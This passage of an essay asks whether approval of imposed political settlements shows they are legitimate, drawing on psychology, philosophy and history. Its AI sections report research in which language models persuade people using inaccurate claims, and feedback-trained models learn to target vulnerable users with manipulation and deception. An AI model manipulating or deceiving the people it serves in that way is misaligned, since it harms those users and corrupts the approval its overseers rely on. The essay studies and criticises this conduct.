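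Studies of other policies give mixed results. *Influence of a University Tobacco-Free Policy on the Attitudes, Perceptions of Compliance* reports that support among smokers at a university that banned tobacco rose from 42 per cent before the ban to 58 per cent a year later. Over the same period, the share of smokers who wanted exceptions rose from 36 to 66 per cent, so greater support did not mean full acceptance. The second survey also included fewer smokers (129, down from 202), and anyone who had quit would no longer have counted as one. *Public acceptability of the UK Soft Drinks Industry Levy* found that support for Britain's tax on sugary drinks stayed between 68 and 70 per cent from four months before the tax until twenty months after. *Local Legislation is Associated With Regional Transgender Attitudes* summarizes research that found attitudes towards gay people in the United States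 and Europe were already improving before same-sex marriage was legalized and improved much faster afterwards. That could be adaptation, but people may also have changed their minds after meeting married gay couples.

Laurin thinks people rationalize most when they feel stuck. In an earlier experiment, *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) found that people viewed a restriction more favorably if it was certain to come, but less favorably if there was still a chance of avoiding it. But in *Sour Grapes Sweet Lemons*, Kay, Jiminez and Jost (2002) found that people who care about an outcome rate it as more desirable as it seems more likely, even before it is certain. If Laurin is right, a regime that closes off every alternative will gain some approval that has nothing to do with its merits, while one that leaves alternatives open may meet more hostility than it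 deserves.

### Does existing make a thing look good?

Laurin's subjects reacted to a change in their own lives, whereas researchers studying existence bias test whether people think better of something merely because it exists. In a 2009 study, the psychologist Scott Eidelman and colleagues told some students that the existing degree requirement was 32 credit hours in the main subject and told others that it was 38. The students tended to favour whichever of the two requirements they believed was in force.

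People also seem to approve more of things that have existed for longer. The University of Arkansas' *Longer is Better?* describes five studies in which people rated a degree requirement, acupuncture, a painting, a tree and a piece of chocolate more highly when they thought these had been around for longer. It is reasonable to trust an old medical practice a little more, since it has had longer to fail, but that doesn't explain why people rated the chocolate more highly.

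More recent studies suggest that the bias is less general. Blanchar, Eidelman and Allen (2024), in *Social change requires more justification than maintaining the status quo*, gave the credit-hours question to 137 students and found no overall preference for the existing rule. But the students wanted stronger reasons for changing a rule (6.4 on a nine-point scale) than for keeping it (5.3). Across all seven samples, with 535 people, the gap averaged 0.69 standard deviations, which is fairly large for a psychology experiment. *Change resistance moderates existence and longevity biases* (2016) found the bias only in people who dislike change. Those who welcome change rated old and common things lower.

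Findings about choices have replicated better. Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four classic scenarios with about 300 people in each of two experiments. In every scenario except one about the colour of a car, people were more likely to choose an option when it was presented as the current arrangement. But people can stick with an arrangement because switching is a nuisance, so these results are evidence of acquiescence more than of approval.

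People may think better of things that existed before they were born, which would matter a great deal for settlements that outlive their founders. Smiley and Fisher (2022), in *The Golden Age Is Behind Us*, told people that an obscure material called aerogel dated from either fifteen years before or fifteen years after their birth. People thought better of it, by 0.25 standard deviations, if they believed it was older than they were. Wu (2025), in *Replication of Study 1 by Smiley & Fisher*, repeated the experiment with 396 people and found a difference of only 0.10, which could easily be chance. Her margin of error included the original result, so the question is still open.

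There is decent evidence that people demand more of a proposed change than of the existing rule, and weaker evidence that they like a rule better because it exists. A settlement may therefore last in large part because people demand more of any replacement, even if nobody has come to like the settlement itself.

### How much approval proves

None of this makes approval worthless as evidence. Its weight depends on how much likelier people are to approve of a good order than of a bad one:

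weight of approval = (probability of approval if the order is good) ÷ (probability of approval if the order is bad)

Statisticians call this a likelihood ratio. To use it, you multiply it by the odds you gave the order of being good before you heard what people thought.

Suppose you start with even odds that a political order is good, and a poll then shows that people approve of it. If people would approve of a good order 90 per cent of the time and of a bad one 30 per cent of the time, approval is three times as likely under a good order, so you should now be 75 per cent confident that the order is good. But in a country where people get used to almost anything, and would approve of a bad order 85 per cent of the time, the ratio is about 1.06. The same poll result should then raise your confidence only from 50 to 51 per cent.

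| Approves if good | Approves if bad | Ratio | Confidence that it is good, after approval | After disapproval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 3.00 | 75% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 46% | 1.96 | 66% | 16% |
| 90% | 85% | 1.06 | 51% | 40% |

The middle row uses the tobacco ban as a rough guide. It assumes that the 16-point rise in smokers' support was all adaptation, and that approval of a bad order would rise as much, from 30 to 46 per cent. Approval would still be useful evidence in that case. The experiments therefore justify discounting approval but not ignoring it. However, they cover only days or months, and people might adapt much more over decades under one settlement.

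The last column shows what to conclude if people disapprove. Where approval is nearly automatic, disapproval should shift your view by ten points, compared with about one for approval. Anyone judging such an order should therefore pay particular attention to the people who complain.

People who have adapted to the same lack of alternatives don't judge independently, so a million approvals may add very little evidence to the first few. Weak evidence adds up when judgments are independent. If a hundred people each approved independently, a ratio of 1.06 multiplied a hundred times would make the odds about 300 to one.

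### Can adapted approval be consent?

Approval can be poor evidence that an arrangement is good and still count as consent, because consent doesn't require choosing well. If you hire a contractor to touch up your green paint, he is entitled to rely on your word, even if you came to like green only because you couldn't afford to repaint.

Some philosophers think the origin of a preference can still weaken consent. In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026), Richard Pettigrew imagines that he admires an ornament of yours, and you offer it to him because your family used to punish you whenever you wanted something for yourself. You sincerely want him to have it, but it seems wrong for him to take it, though less wrong than if he had threatened you.

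Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, distinguishes two kinds of autonomy that may explain this. One is sovereignty, or having the final say over your own life. The other is non-alienation, which roughly means living by values that are truly your own. The gift of the ornament respects your sovereignty, but the family's bullying may have left you with values that are not fully yours. Pettigrew (2024) explains in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?* that Enoch thinks such choices lack the usual protection against interference. This idea is dangerous because a new ruler could call people's loyalty to the old order adaptive and override it.

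Pettigrew thinks that injustice in a preference's history doesn't always spoil consent. He describes Holt, who never wanted children but has one under pressure from a partner and a society that punishes childless people. Raising the child changes how Holt sees parenthood, and games that once looked dull now seem like a way to bond. If Holt later agrees to a second child, Pettigrew thinks that consent is fully effective, because Holt came to value parenthood by paying close attention to it. But the owner of the ornament acquired generous wishes out of fear, and so had little chance to decide whether to have them. Restricting people's access to information does similar damage, since they can't weigh ideas they have never encountered.

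The distinction is helpful, but attention and rationalization may be hard to tell apart. A parent who can't undo having a child has a strong reason to find the games rewarding, and would sincerely describe the change as finally seeing them properly. Holt's later consent also covers only the second child, and doesn't excuse the people who forced the first one.

Approval of an imposed settlement usually fails as consent because the lack of alternatives that made people adapt also left them unable to refuse, whatever they felt. How they came to approve starts to matter once they get a real choice, such as a free referendum thirty years later. On Pettigrew's account, voters who knew of alternatives and came to value the settlement by living under it could authorize it from that point on. The consent of voters who had been afraid to dislike it, or had never heard of anything else, would count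 for less.

### Telling adaptation from learning

Timing is one clue to whether approval comes from learning or from adapting to a lack of alternatives. Laurin's subjects changed their minds within days, when most had little experience to learn from. Approval that rises after a particular success, such as a government losing an election and leaving peacefully, looks more like learning. A slow rise alone could reflect either learning or habit, since both grow slowly.

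Another useful check is whether people can still find fault with what they support. Support for Britain's drinks tax held steady after it began, but the share of people who thought it effective fell from 72 to 67 per cent, so they were apparently still judging its results. If approval of a constitution stays at 90 per cent through prosperity, famine and scandal, it is probably poor evidence of the constitution's merits.

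Elster's idea of lowering the vine suggests asking people who have experienced an alternative, for example by living abroad or under the previous regime. If they still prefer their own order, their approval carries more weight. But people who emigrate were often unhappy to begin with, and those who come back may have returned for their families rather than for the political order. Someone who changes her mind abroad may also have adapted to her new country. Nussbaum's women in Andhra Pradesh changed their views after a government programme, and a sceptic could attribute the change to persuasion. That objection matters less for clean water, which is easy to defend on other grounds, than for a second chamber of parliament, which is not.

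The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord offer a reversal test for cases where nobody can try an alternative. *Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement* describes it as a tool for exposing status quo bias. For example, a voter who opposes lowering the majority needed to amend the constitution from two-thirds to 60 per cent would be asked whether she would raise it to 75 per cent instead. If she opposes that too, she should be able to explain why two-thirds is about right. She may have a good answer, perhaps that parties have built their plans around the present figure. But the test can't detect adaptation in someone who answers well, since a person who has spent her life under one constitution has usually heard plenty of arguments for it.

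## Approval produced by those who rule

Rulers often try to make people like the constitution they live under. Engineered endorsement is approval that rulers deliberately produce and later use to justify their rule. An adaptive preference can form without such planning, as when the fox gives up on the grapes or people simply get used to a constitution. Suppose the contractor who painted your house green also ran the village school, where he taught your children that white houses are ugly. If he later cites their gratitude as proof that he did the right thing, he is relying on approval he produced himself.

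He could have taught the children to be just as grateful for purple, so their gratitude is almost no evidence that green is the better colour. They may still be sincere, and green may in fact be better.

States also shape opinion through ordinary education, so a definition of engineered approval that covered every civics lesson would be useless. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) contrasts rhetoric, which tries to persuade an audience for a given purpose, with Socratic philosophical inquiry, which leaves people to make their own judgements. By that standard, a teacher who has pupils read the constitution's best critics and accepts that some will agree with those critics is educating, while one who counts it as failure if any pupil disapproves is engineering approval. Most schools probably do some of each. It also matters who sets the syllabus, because if an elected government commissions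 flattering textbooks, its opponents can replace them when they take office.

### Chinese textbooks and East German attitudes

Between 2004 and 2010, China introduced new school textbooks explicitly intended to shape young people's ideology. Provinces switched in different years, which gave economists something close to an experiment. In *Curriculum and Ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2014) surveyed 2,000 students at Peking University, some taught under the old curriculum and some under the new one. Because students of different ages or from different provinces may disagree anyway, the researchers in effect took the change in attitudes between older and younger students from a province that switched, and subtracted the change between the same year groups in provinces that didn't.

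Cantoni and colleagues found that students who had used the new textbooks thought better of China's governance, had different views on democracy and were more sceptical of free markets. The evidence on students' behaviour was mixed. Some may only have learned which answers the government likes. They also attended one of China's most selective universities, so they had presumably studied their textbooks harder than most teenagers. Still, the government had written down what it wanted students to believe, and on several points the students who used its new books believed it more. The study compares one set of official textbooks with another, so it can't show the effect of a whole childhood of official schooling.

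The division of Germany was a longer natural experiment. From 1945 to 1990, which side of the border people lived on had little to do with their opinions about economics. *Goodbye Lenin (or Not?)* (Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2007) found that after reunification East Germans wanted more state intervention than West Germans did, even allowing for their different economic incentives. The gap was especially large among older people, who had lived under communism for longer. It was closing, and the economists calculated that it would take one to two generations to disappear. That may have been optimistic, since *Good Bye Lenin Revisited* found that East Germans still favoured redistribution more strongly 27 years after reunification, and that convergence had slowed. People born after reunification seemed to have picked up their parents' views.

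The rulers may not have engineered all of this. According to *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences*, the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the first study, the gap could come from indoctrination in schools or from people simply getting used to an intrusive public sector. The rulers influenced what people wanted from a government, but did not persuade them to keep the one they had. They controlled the schools and newspapers for four decades, yet East Germany's first freely elected parliament voted by a large majority to join West Germany.

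### Political persuasion by chatbots

Unlike a textbook, which gives every pupil the same argument, a chatbot can answer each person's objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments on this, in which 76,977 British adults talked to a chatbot running one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of about nine minutes with a model instructed to change their mind.

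In the average condition, the conversation moved people by 9.4 points compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move them by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 if they had disagreed to begin with. A month after people had talked to one of the models, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained.

The models were most persuasive when they packed the conversation with factual claims. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than one point. But accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. In fact-checking, 81 per cent of all claims were rated accurate, but for one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o the share fell from 78 per cent to 62 per cent when its instructions stressed information. In the most persuasive conditions, nearly 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate. However, the false claims don't seem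 to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but persuaded no better.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with skilled human persuaders. The models beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points, and even the best human scored below the models' average. Five to ten months later, the models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. Participants were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations with AI can also change behaviour, which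 it measured with petitions, among other things.

If the effect of one conversation fades, a ruler would have to keep persuading people, and might prefer to do it covertly. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever there was a natural opening. Their views moved by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

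The chatbot rarely had a natural opening to mention the policy, and four in ten people in the stealth group never saw it come up. The group still rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than a control group did, and was less willing to keep using it.

This is reassuring about a company that secretly edits its chatbot's instructions, because its users can leave, but less so about a government. A government needn't hide its persuasion, can raise the subject in every school and office, and may leave people no other chatbot to switch to. None of these experiments tested those conditions, and extrapolating from a nine-minute chat to thirty years of rule would be guesswork. The studies of China and East Germany do cover years or decades, but they concern older methods.

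### When later approval is the reward

An AI system can also produce approval that nobody told it to produce, if its developers score it on how satisfied people are afterwards. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, use a simple model to show why. Standard models of this kind use a fixed reward function, R, which gives each action a number for how good it is. Carroll and colleagues let R depend on the person's state of mind, θ, and let the system's actions change θ. Suppose the system acts H times and the person judges everything it did at the end. Leaving out the surrounding circumstances, its score is:

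score = R(action 1; θ at the end) + R(action 2; θ at the end) + … + R(action H; θ at the end)

The system can raise this score by doing things the person already values, or by changing θ so that the person comes to value whatever it did. The formula doesn't include the person's initial state of mind, so how much they would have hated the result beforehand doesn't affect the score.

In one of the paper's examples, a system can either leave a man called Bob alone or show him conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist. As he is now, Bob rates being shown them at −100. Once converted, he rates it at +100. If being left alone is worth zero, three rounds give these totals:

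| Whose opinion sets the score | Leave Bob alone | Show him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at the start | 0 | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 |
| Bob in each round | 0 | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 |
| Bob at the end | 0 | +100 + 100 + 100 = +300 |

If the score depends on Bob's final opinion, the system scores higher by converting him even when it acts only once. If the score depends on his opinion in each round, converting him makes no net difference after two rounds and raises the total from the third onwards, so planning further ahead makes conversion more attractive. A government that judged its AI advisers by citizens' approval of the constitution in ten years' time would give them the incentive in the bottom row. The advisers could raise approval by improving the constitution or by influencing the citizens, and might find the second easier.

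Using Bob's initial opinion can also reward unwelcome influence. If he had started out as a conspiracy theorist, the system would have a reason to keep him one, and to convert him back if he changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of setting the score, and find that each either rewards some unwelcome influence or makes the system too cautious to be much use. One of their own proposals allows the system to influence someone only if every version of that person would think the result at least as good as being left alone, which in Bob's case means the system does nothing.

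They also point out that the same numbers can describe a welcome change. A boy might value piano lessons at −100 and later at +100. Distinguishing education from engineering therefore requires looking at how the change came about, not just at the numbers. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) similarly argues that an AI system should follow changes of mind that come from deliberation and may ignore some others, which requires knowing what caused them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes using higher-level preferences to limit how far a system may shift what someone believes or wants. That would help only if the system couldn't also shift those higher-level preferences.

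The incentive has already produced manipulation in tests. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else. Real people may be harder to fool than simulated ones, but a government that tested such a system on a few dozen typical citizens could easily miss the problem. Approval that arises this way is engineered endorsement only if the rulers intended it, but it is no better as evidence if they didn't.

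### Values first, endorsement later

Anthropic trains its AI model, Claude, partly on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long description of the character it hopes Claude will have. Anthropic chose the values, trains Claude to have them, and hopes Claude will come to endorse them. A regime follows the same order when it writes a constitution and then teaches it in schools. However, the document uses "constitution" largely in the sense of what constitutes Claude. It isn't a political settlement, and nobody knows whether Claude has interests that anyone could wrong.

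Askell and colleagues want Claude to endorse its values partly for Claude's own sake. They also think that values imposed from outside can crack under pressure, and that a mind that has examined and endorsed its values will hold to them more steadily. They want the endorsement for these reasons but don't treat it as permission.

Anthropic asks current models for feedback on the document to find out where Claude disagrees, and it hopes to develop more formal methods. It has also committed to interviewing models before it retires them and recording their preferences about future ones. Askell and colleagues say that if Claude didn't want to work for Anthropic, they would want to know and might change their approach, though they would weigh this against their commercial strategy and other considerations. They also don't want Claude's acceptance of human oversight to depend on whether it agrees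 with their reasons. They argue that training is imperfect, so people must be able to correct a model whose values have gone wrong. This precaution is sensible, but it means Claude isn't free to refuse oversight even when it objects.

The document openly acknowledges much of this. It raises the question of what sort of consent Claude can give to research on it, and says that deploying Claude for revenue and restricting its options raise similar questions. It accepts that Claude differs from an employee in its rights, its pay and its consent to the role. It also says that Anthropic has far more influence over Claude than a parent has over a child, and a commercial incentive that might affect which traits Anthropic brings out in Claude.

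In Anthropic's defence, people also get their characters from nature and upbringing, and we usually still regard their values as their own. An essay on the legal site Lawfare treats the document as an attempt to build a person, and calls its account of what kind of person "remarkably sophisticated". The comparison with upbringing is a good answer to the claim that trained values can't belong to Claude, but it doesn't make Claude's agreement evidence that Anthropic chose well. If parents bring up their daughter to value honesty, that value may be entirely her own, but her agreement doesn't prove that they were right to teach it.

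The version of Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* online in late November 2026 says that the document plays a crucial role in training and that its content "directly shapes Claude’s behavior". If so, Claude's agreement with it is weak evidence, and any disagreement that survives training is considerably stronger evidence. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic commit to asking both Askell and the latest Claude Opus model about every change, and say publicly when it overrides either of them. Outsiders would then hear about some of Claude's objections, though its approval still wouldn't be independent. That approval would fully become engineered endorsement only if Anthropic used it to justify its control over Claude.

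### How to test for independence

All approval has causes, so a better question about its independence is whether people would still approve if the ruler hadn't been trying to make them. Nobody can observe this directly, but several tests give some indication.

One approach is to rely on what people thought before the ruler began influencing them. Like Chwang's reply on brainwashing, this doesn't help with people who have no earlier opinion, such as anyone born under the settlement. In China, even the students who had used the old textbooks had learned from a government syllabus. Earlier opinions can also be worse than later ones. In 1951 many West Germans felt nostalgia for the prewar Nazi years, and it would be perverse to prefer that to the judgement they reached after thirty years of democracy.

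Another test is whether people can hear rival views. Formal permission to disagree may not be enough if one side can say far more than the other. In the contest with the debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found that an unrestricted model made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When they limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. An opposition that is allowed to print leaflets has little chance of an equal hearing if the government runs a chatbot in every home.

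A ruler could also disclose the influence and see whether the approval survives. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) gave some participants a brief warning that chatbots can have instructions to persuade and may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning cut the change in people's beliefs by about half. The remaining change may reflect good arguments, or influence that people can't resist even when they know about it, so approval that survives disclosure isn't necessarily independent. Japan's constitution does fairly well on this test, since most Japanese still wanted to keep Article 9 long after the American role in drafting it was public knowledge, though by then they had also had years to get used to it.

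Asking people whether they feel manipulated is a poor substitute for disclosure. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), when an AI agent used personal context, it influenced people's decisions more, but they didn't find it any more or less trustworthy or competent. The paper instead recommends measuring how far people move from an initial judgement.

The most important condition is probably that whoever benefits from the approval doesn't control how people form it. A ruler with that control can decide which rivals get a hearing and what to disclose, and can wait until few people remember thinking otherwise. Control is also easier to check than states of mind, because outsiders can find out who commissions the textbooks and who writes a chatbot's instructions. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion by a chatbot has to appear in its answers, so independent auditors could detect it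 by repeatedly asking the same questions and checking whether the answers change.

Applied strictly, this test would disqualify approval of any elected government that runs schools. A reasonable version requires only that no beneficiary control all the main sources of information, and that its rivals have a real chance to take over those it does control. Even then, the effects of past control can last a long time. East Germany's rulers lost control of its schools in 1990, but some of the attitudes formed under their rule have passed to people who never attended those schools.

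## Whose endorsement counts when a settlement shapes who comes to exist

A ruler can change the result of a later vote without changing anyone's opinions, by changing who is there to vote. The voters also change under every settlement, as the people who lived through the founding die and others take their place.

### Jefferson's nineteen years

In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* (September 1789), Jefferson asked whether one generation has a right to bind another. He answered that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning each generation may use it and take its produce but doesn't own it. He thought the dead have no rights over it, so their debts and laws should lapse with them.

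To find out when, Jefferson first imagined a generation that comes of age together at 21 and dies together 34 years later. At 21 its members could bind themselves for 34 years, and at 54 for only one. In reality people die and come of age all the time, so he looked for a single term that would hold from any starting date. He chose the time it takes for half the adults alive on that date to die, and worked it out from the naturalist Buffon's table of 23,994 deaths:

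1. Suppose that 23,994 people are born every year and die at the ages in the table. The population then stays at 617,703, of whom 348,417 are over 21.
2. Each year 10,675 people turn 21. The number of adults stays the same, so as many adults must die.
3. Half the adults alive on any given day will be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years.

At that point about 174,000 of the original adults remain, along with an equal number of newcomers who had no say in the old laws. From then on the newcomers are the majority. Jefferson concluded that every constitution and every law expires after 19 years, and that enforcing it for longer is "an act of force and not of right".

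Jefferson's limit of nineteen years is quite generous, because it fits only a law that every adult supported. If 60 per cent supported it, its surviving supporters would fall to half the electorate once one in six of them had died, which would take about six years at an even rate of deaths. Jefferson could reply that a majority decides for everyone, so the outvoted also count among a law's makers.

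### Madison and Paine on silence

In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison replied in February 1790 that the idea was a great one but wouldn't work. A government that people kept revising would lose the respect that comes with age, which he thought useful even in the most enlightened country. Regular revision would breed factions, and if a renewal failed there might be no government at all. If ordinary laws lapsed too, so would most property rights. He also thought the living owed something for the improvements the dead had made, and for debts that benefited the living, such as those incurred to repel an invader.

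Madison's solution was to infer assent to established laws "where no positive dissent appears". He doubted that any society could do without tacit assent, because majority rule itself rests on an agreement to accept what majorities decide, and people born later never made that agreement. Unless they can assent tacitly, each newcomer would have to accept majority rule expressly, or everyone would have to pass every law again unanimously.

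This is a good argument that a society needs some way to bind newcomers, but it doesn't show that they have assented. Madison's rule also doesn't cover a newcomer who openly objects and has to obey anyway.

Paine, in *The Rights of Man* (1791), came close to Madison's view while attacking the idea that the dead can rule the living. Edmund Burke had quoted the English Parliament's promise, made after the revolution of 1688, that the people and their descendants would submit to William and Mary and their heirs for ever. Paine replied that no Parliament could bind posterity. Old laws stay in force, he argued, because the living could repeal them and haven't, and "the non-repealing passes for consent". But he thought this kind of consent couldn't justify a clause meant to last for ever, since such a clause denies the living the power to repeal it.

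### When repeal is hard

Jefferson had already answered this argument in his letter. He wrote that a power of repeal would be as good as an expiry date only if the majority could always get its way "fairly and without impediment". In practice, he said, the people can't assemble, their representation is unequal, and factions and bribery get in the way. Madison conceded that a power to repeal protects people less well against oppression than a chance to refuse renewal does. But he pointed out that the obstacles to repealing bad laws would also prevent the renewal of good ones.

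How strongly non-repeal indicates consent depends on the majority required for repeal, as with Japan's unamended constitution. If everyone votes and a simple majority is enough, a law survives only if at least half the voters want to keep it. If repeal takes three-quarters, just over a quarter of voters can keep the law in force. Paine's maxim is therefore reasonable for an ordinary statute but weak for an entrenched constitution. His reason for rejecting perpetual clauses also seems to apply, to a lesser degree, to any clause that is very hard to repeal.

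In 1792 Paine himself proposed a constitutional review every 21 years. If the old constitution stays in force until voters change it, a regular review avoids the gap in government that Madison warned of and still lets each generation decide whether to keep its constitution, as Jefferson wanted. The American states that ask voters every 20 years whether to call a constitutional convention do much the same.

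### People who owe their existence to a settlement

Jefferson, Madison and Paine wrote as if the next generation would consist of the same people whatever the founders did. Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, shows why this is wrong. He imagines a 14-year-old girl who decides to have a child. Because she is so young, she gives him a bad start, though his life is still worth living. If she had waited several years, a different egg and sperm would have produced a different child, and this boy would never have existed. Her decision therefore can't have been worse for him, even though it is natural to say that she should have waited for his sake.

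Large policies affect who is born, because they change whom people marry and when they conceive. Parfit thinks that after one or two centuries, nobody living in the community would have been born under the alternative policy. He suggests asking how many of us would exist if nobody had invented railways or cars. An imposed border or constitution very likely has the same effect, especially if it came with a war. Two centuries later, everyone who votes on the settlement owes their existence to it. If their lives are worth living, they can't say the settlement left them worse off.

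Parfit considers whether a boy born to a 14-year-old girl could complain that she violated his right to a good start in life. A middle-aged man once wrote angrily to *The Times* after a politician had welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies. His mother had been 14 and his early years had been hard, but he was glad to be alive. Parfit notes that such a man could say "I waive this right", which would undermine any objection made on his behalf.

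Hurley and Weinberg (2015), in *Whose Problem Is Non-Identity?*, reply that a person who is glad to exist has not thereby waived any complaint. If we imagine asking the man to choose between a hard childhood and no life at all, he answers under a dire threat, and the person who wronged him created the choice. If we instead rely only on his view that he is better off alive, he may still have a complaint, like the owner of the bag with the scorpion in it.

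Hurley and Weinberg seem right about gladness. But someone does more than feel glad if he says outright, knowing the facts and under no pressure, that he has no complaint. It is hard to see who could overrule him, though his waiver covers only himself. Parfit accepts that people who owed their existence to a harmful policy might not all react as this man did, so some could keep their complaint no matter how many others gave theirs up.

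Non-identity also excuses much less of a settlement than it first appears to, because a government could change most of what it does to living people without affecting whether they exist. Suppose a woman owes her existence to a border that soldiers drew in 1850, and the state behind it won't let her vote. She can't say that the border made her worse off, but she can complain about the vote, because she would still exist if the government gave it to her tomorrow. Parfit describes leaving broken glass in a wood, where it wounds a child a hundred years later. If he had buried the glass, the same child would have walked through unharmed.

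### Complaints from people who never exist

People who would have been born under a different settlement can't complain that they weren't, because they don't exist. The founding can still have been a mistake. Parfit thinks the girl in his example should have waited to have a child, because if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived. By that standard, a settlement that leads to poorer and less free lives is bad even if it wrongs nobody born later and everyone alive two centuries later approves of it. Harman (2004), in *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?*, holds instead that acts like the girl's harm the people they create, and that this harm explains why the acts are wrong. On her view, later generations may have a complaint about the settlement.

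People born under a settlement can't complain that its founders failed to ask them. Like the hotel company that didn't yet exist when its promoters bought the wine, they weren't there to agree or refuse. Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, makes this argument about changes to inherited genes. He argues that if it is confused to speak of unborn people consenting now, it is equally confused to object that they haven't. He thinks we owe it to them instead to leave them able to reason about right and wrong and to act on their conclusions. A settlement that kept later generations ignorant, or gave them no means of changing it, would fail that standard even if they came to endorse it.

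### Glad either way

Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, explains why later gladness can be reasonable without showing that an act was right. A 14-year-old might think that if she has a baby now, she will love him and be glad, so she should have him now. Harman agrees that she would reasonably be glad. But if she waits until her twenties, she will have a different child and be glad that she waited. By the same reasoning, she should both have a baby now and wait.

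Predicting your own gladness can be a good way to decide. Harman expects to be glad tomorrow if she works on her paper tonight instead of going to a film. That is good evidence that she should work, since she would be glad because working was the better choice. The mother's gladness, by contrast, comes from her love for a particular child. She can't have that love before he exists, and once she has it she can prefer that he exists while admitting that it would have been better to wait. Harman adds that gladness is a poor guide if it comes from misleading evidence, or from being unable to identify with the person you would otherwise have become.

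Feeling strongly in hindsight that a choice was right is no better evidence that it was. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and is only just managing. A fifth would leave her and the other four considerably worse off. Mary shouldn't have the child, even though she would find the thought of life without it unbearable if she did, and would feel only mild satisfaction at her prudence if she didn't.

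People become attached to countries in a similar way. A woman whose parents met in the new capital, and whose friends come from provinces that the founders united by force, may reasonably be glad of the settlement. Under a different settlement, she might have had other friends and been just as glad. If people would approve of whichever settlement they got, their approval is no evidence that the founders chose well.

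Wallace's 2013 book, which he summarizes in *Précis of The View from Here* (2016), reaches a bleaker conclusion. He defines regretting something as preferring on the whole that it had gone otherwise, and affirming it as preferring that it hadn't. A mother who loves her child is committed to affirming her decision to conceive, because the child wouldn't exist without it. Wallace thinks this commitment extends to everything else the child's existence required, which for all we know includes atrocities. He calls the result a modest form of nihilism. But he denies that being unable to regret a decision justifies it after the fact.

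Affirming a child's existence may not commit someone to affirming the atrocity that made it possible. A man whose grandparents met as refugees may love his life and still sincerely wish that nobody had driven them out, even though he would then never have been born. But if Wallace is right, citizens may be unable to wish that a founding they know was wrong had never happened. Their reluctance to condemn it would come from love for the people and projects that depend on it, so it wouldn't be evidence in the founders' favour.

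### Settlers and exiles

Births and deaths change an electorate slowly, but a ruler can change it much faster by bringing some people in and driving others out. Suppose that 80,000 of a territory's 100,000 adults oppose its annexation. The new ruler expels 40,000 of these opponents and brings in 100,000 adult settlers, of whom 90,000 support the annexation. A majority now supports it, though nobody has changed their mind.

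| Who votes | For | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone present at the annexation, including exiles | 20,000 | 80,000 | 20% |
| Original residents who are still there | 20,000 | 40,000 | 33% |
| Everyone living there now | 110,000 | 50,000 | 69% |

The 69 per cent vote for the annexation reflects the ruler's population policy, since the annexation would still win with 56 per cent even if every original supporter who stayed turned against it.

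In Western Sahara, Morocco and the Polisario Front, an independence movement, spent years arguing about the list of eligible voters. Spain counted about 74,000 Sahrawis there in 1974, shortly before it gave up the colony. Morocco took over most of the territory, and tens of thousands of Sahrawis fled to camps in Algeria. The Polisario Front fought Morocco until a UN ceasefire in 1991. Both sides had accepted a plan for a referendum, due in January 1992, in which voters would choose between independence and joining Morocco.

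Polisario wanted an electorate based on the Spanish census. Morocco wanted to add many people living in Morocco who, it argued, belonged to Sahrawi tribes. Morocco had a case, because the census had missed some nomads and others had fled north during colonial fighting in 1958, but it also expected these people to vote its way. By the end of 1999, UN officials had interviewed nearly 200,000 applicants and accepted about 86,000. More than 130,000 appeals followed, and the UN never held the vote.

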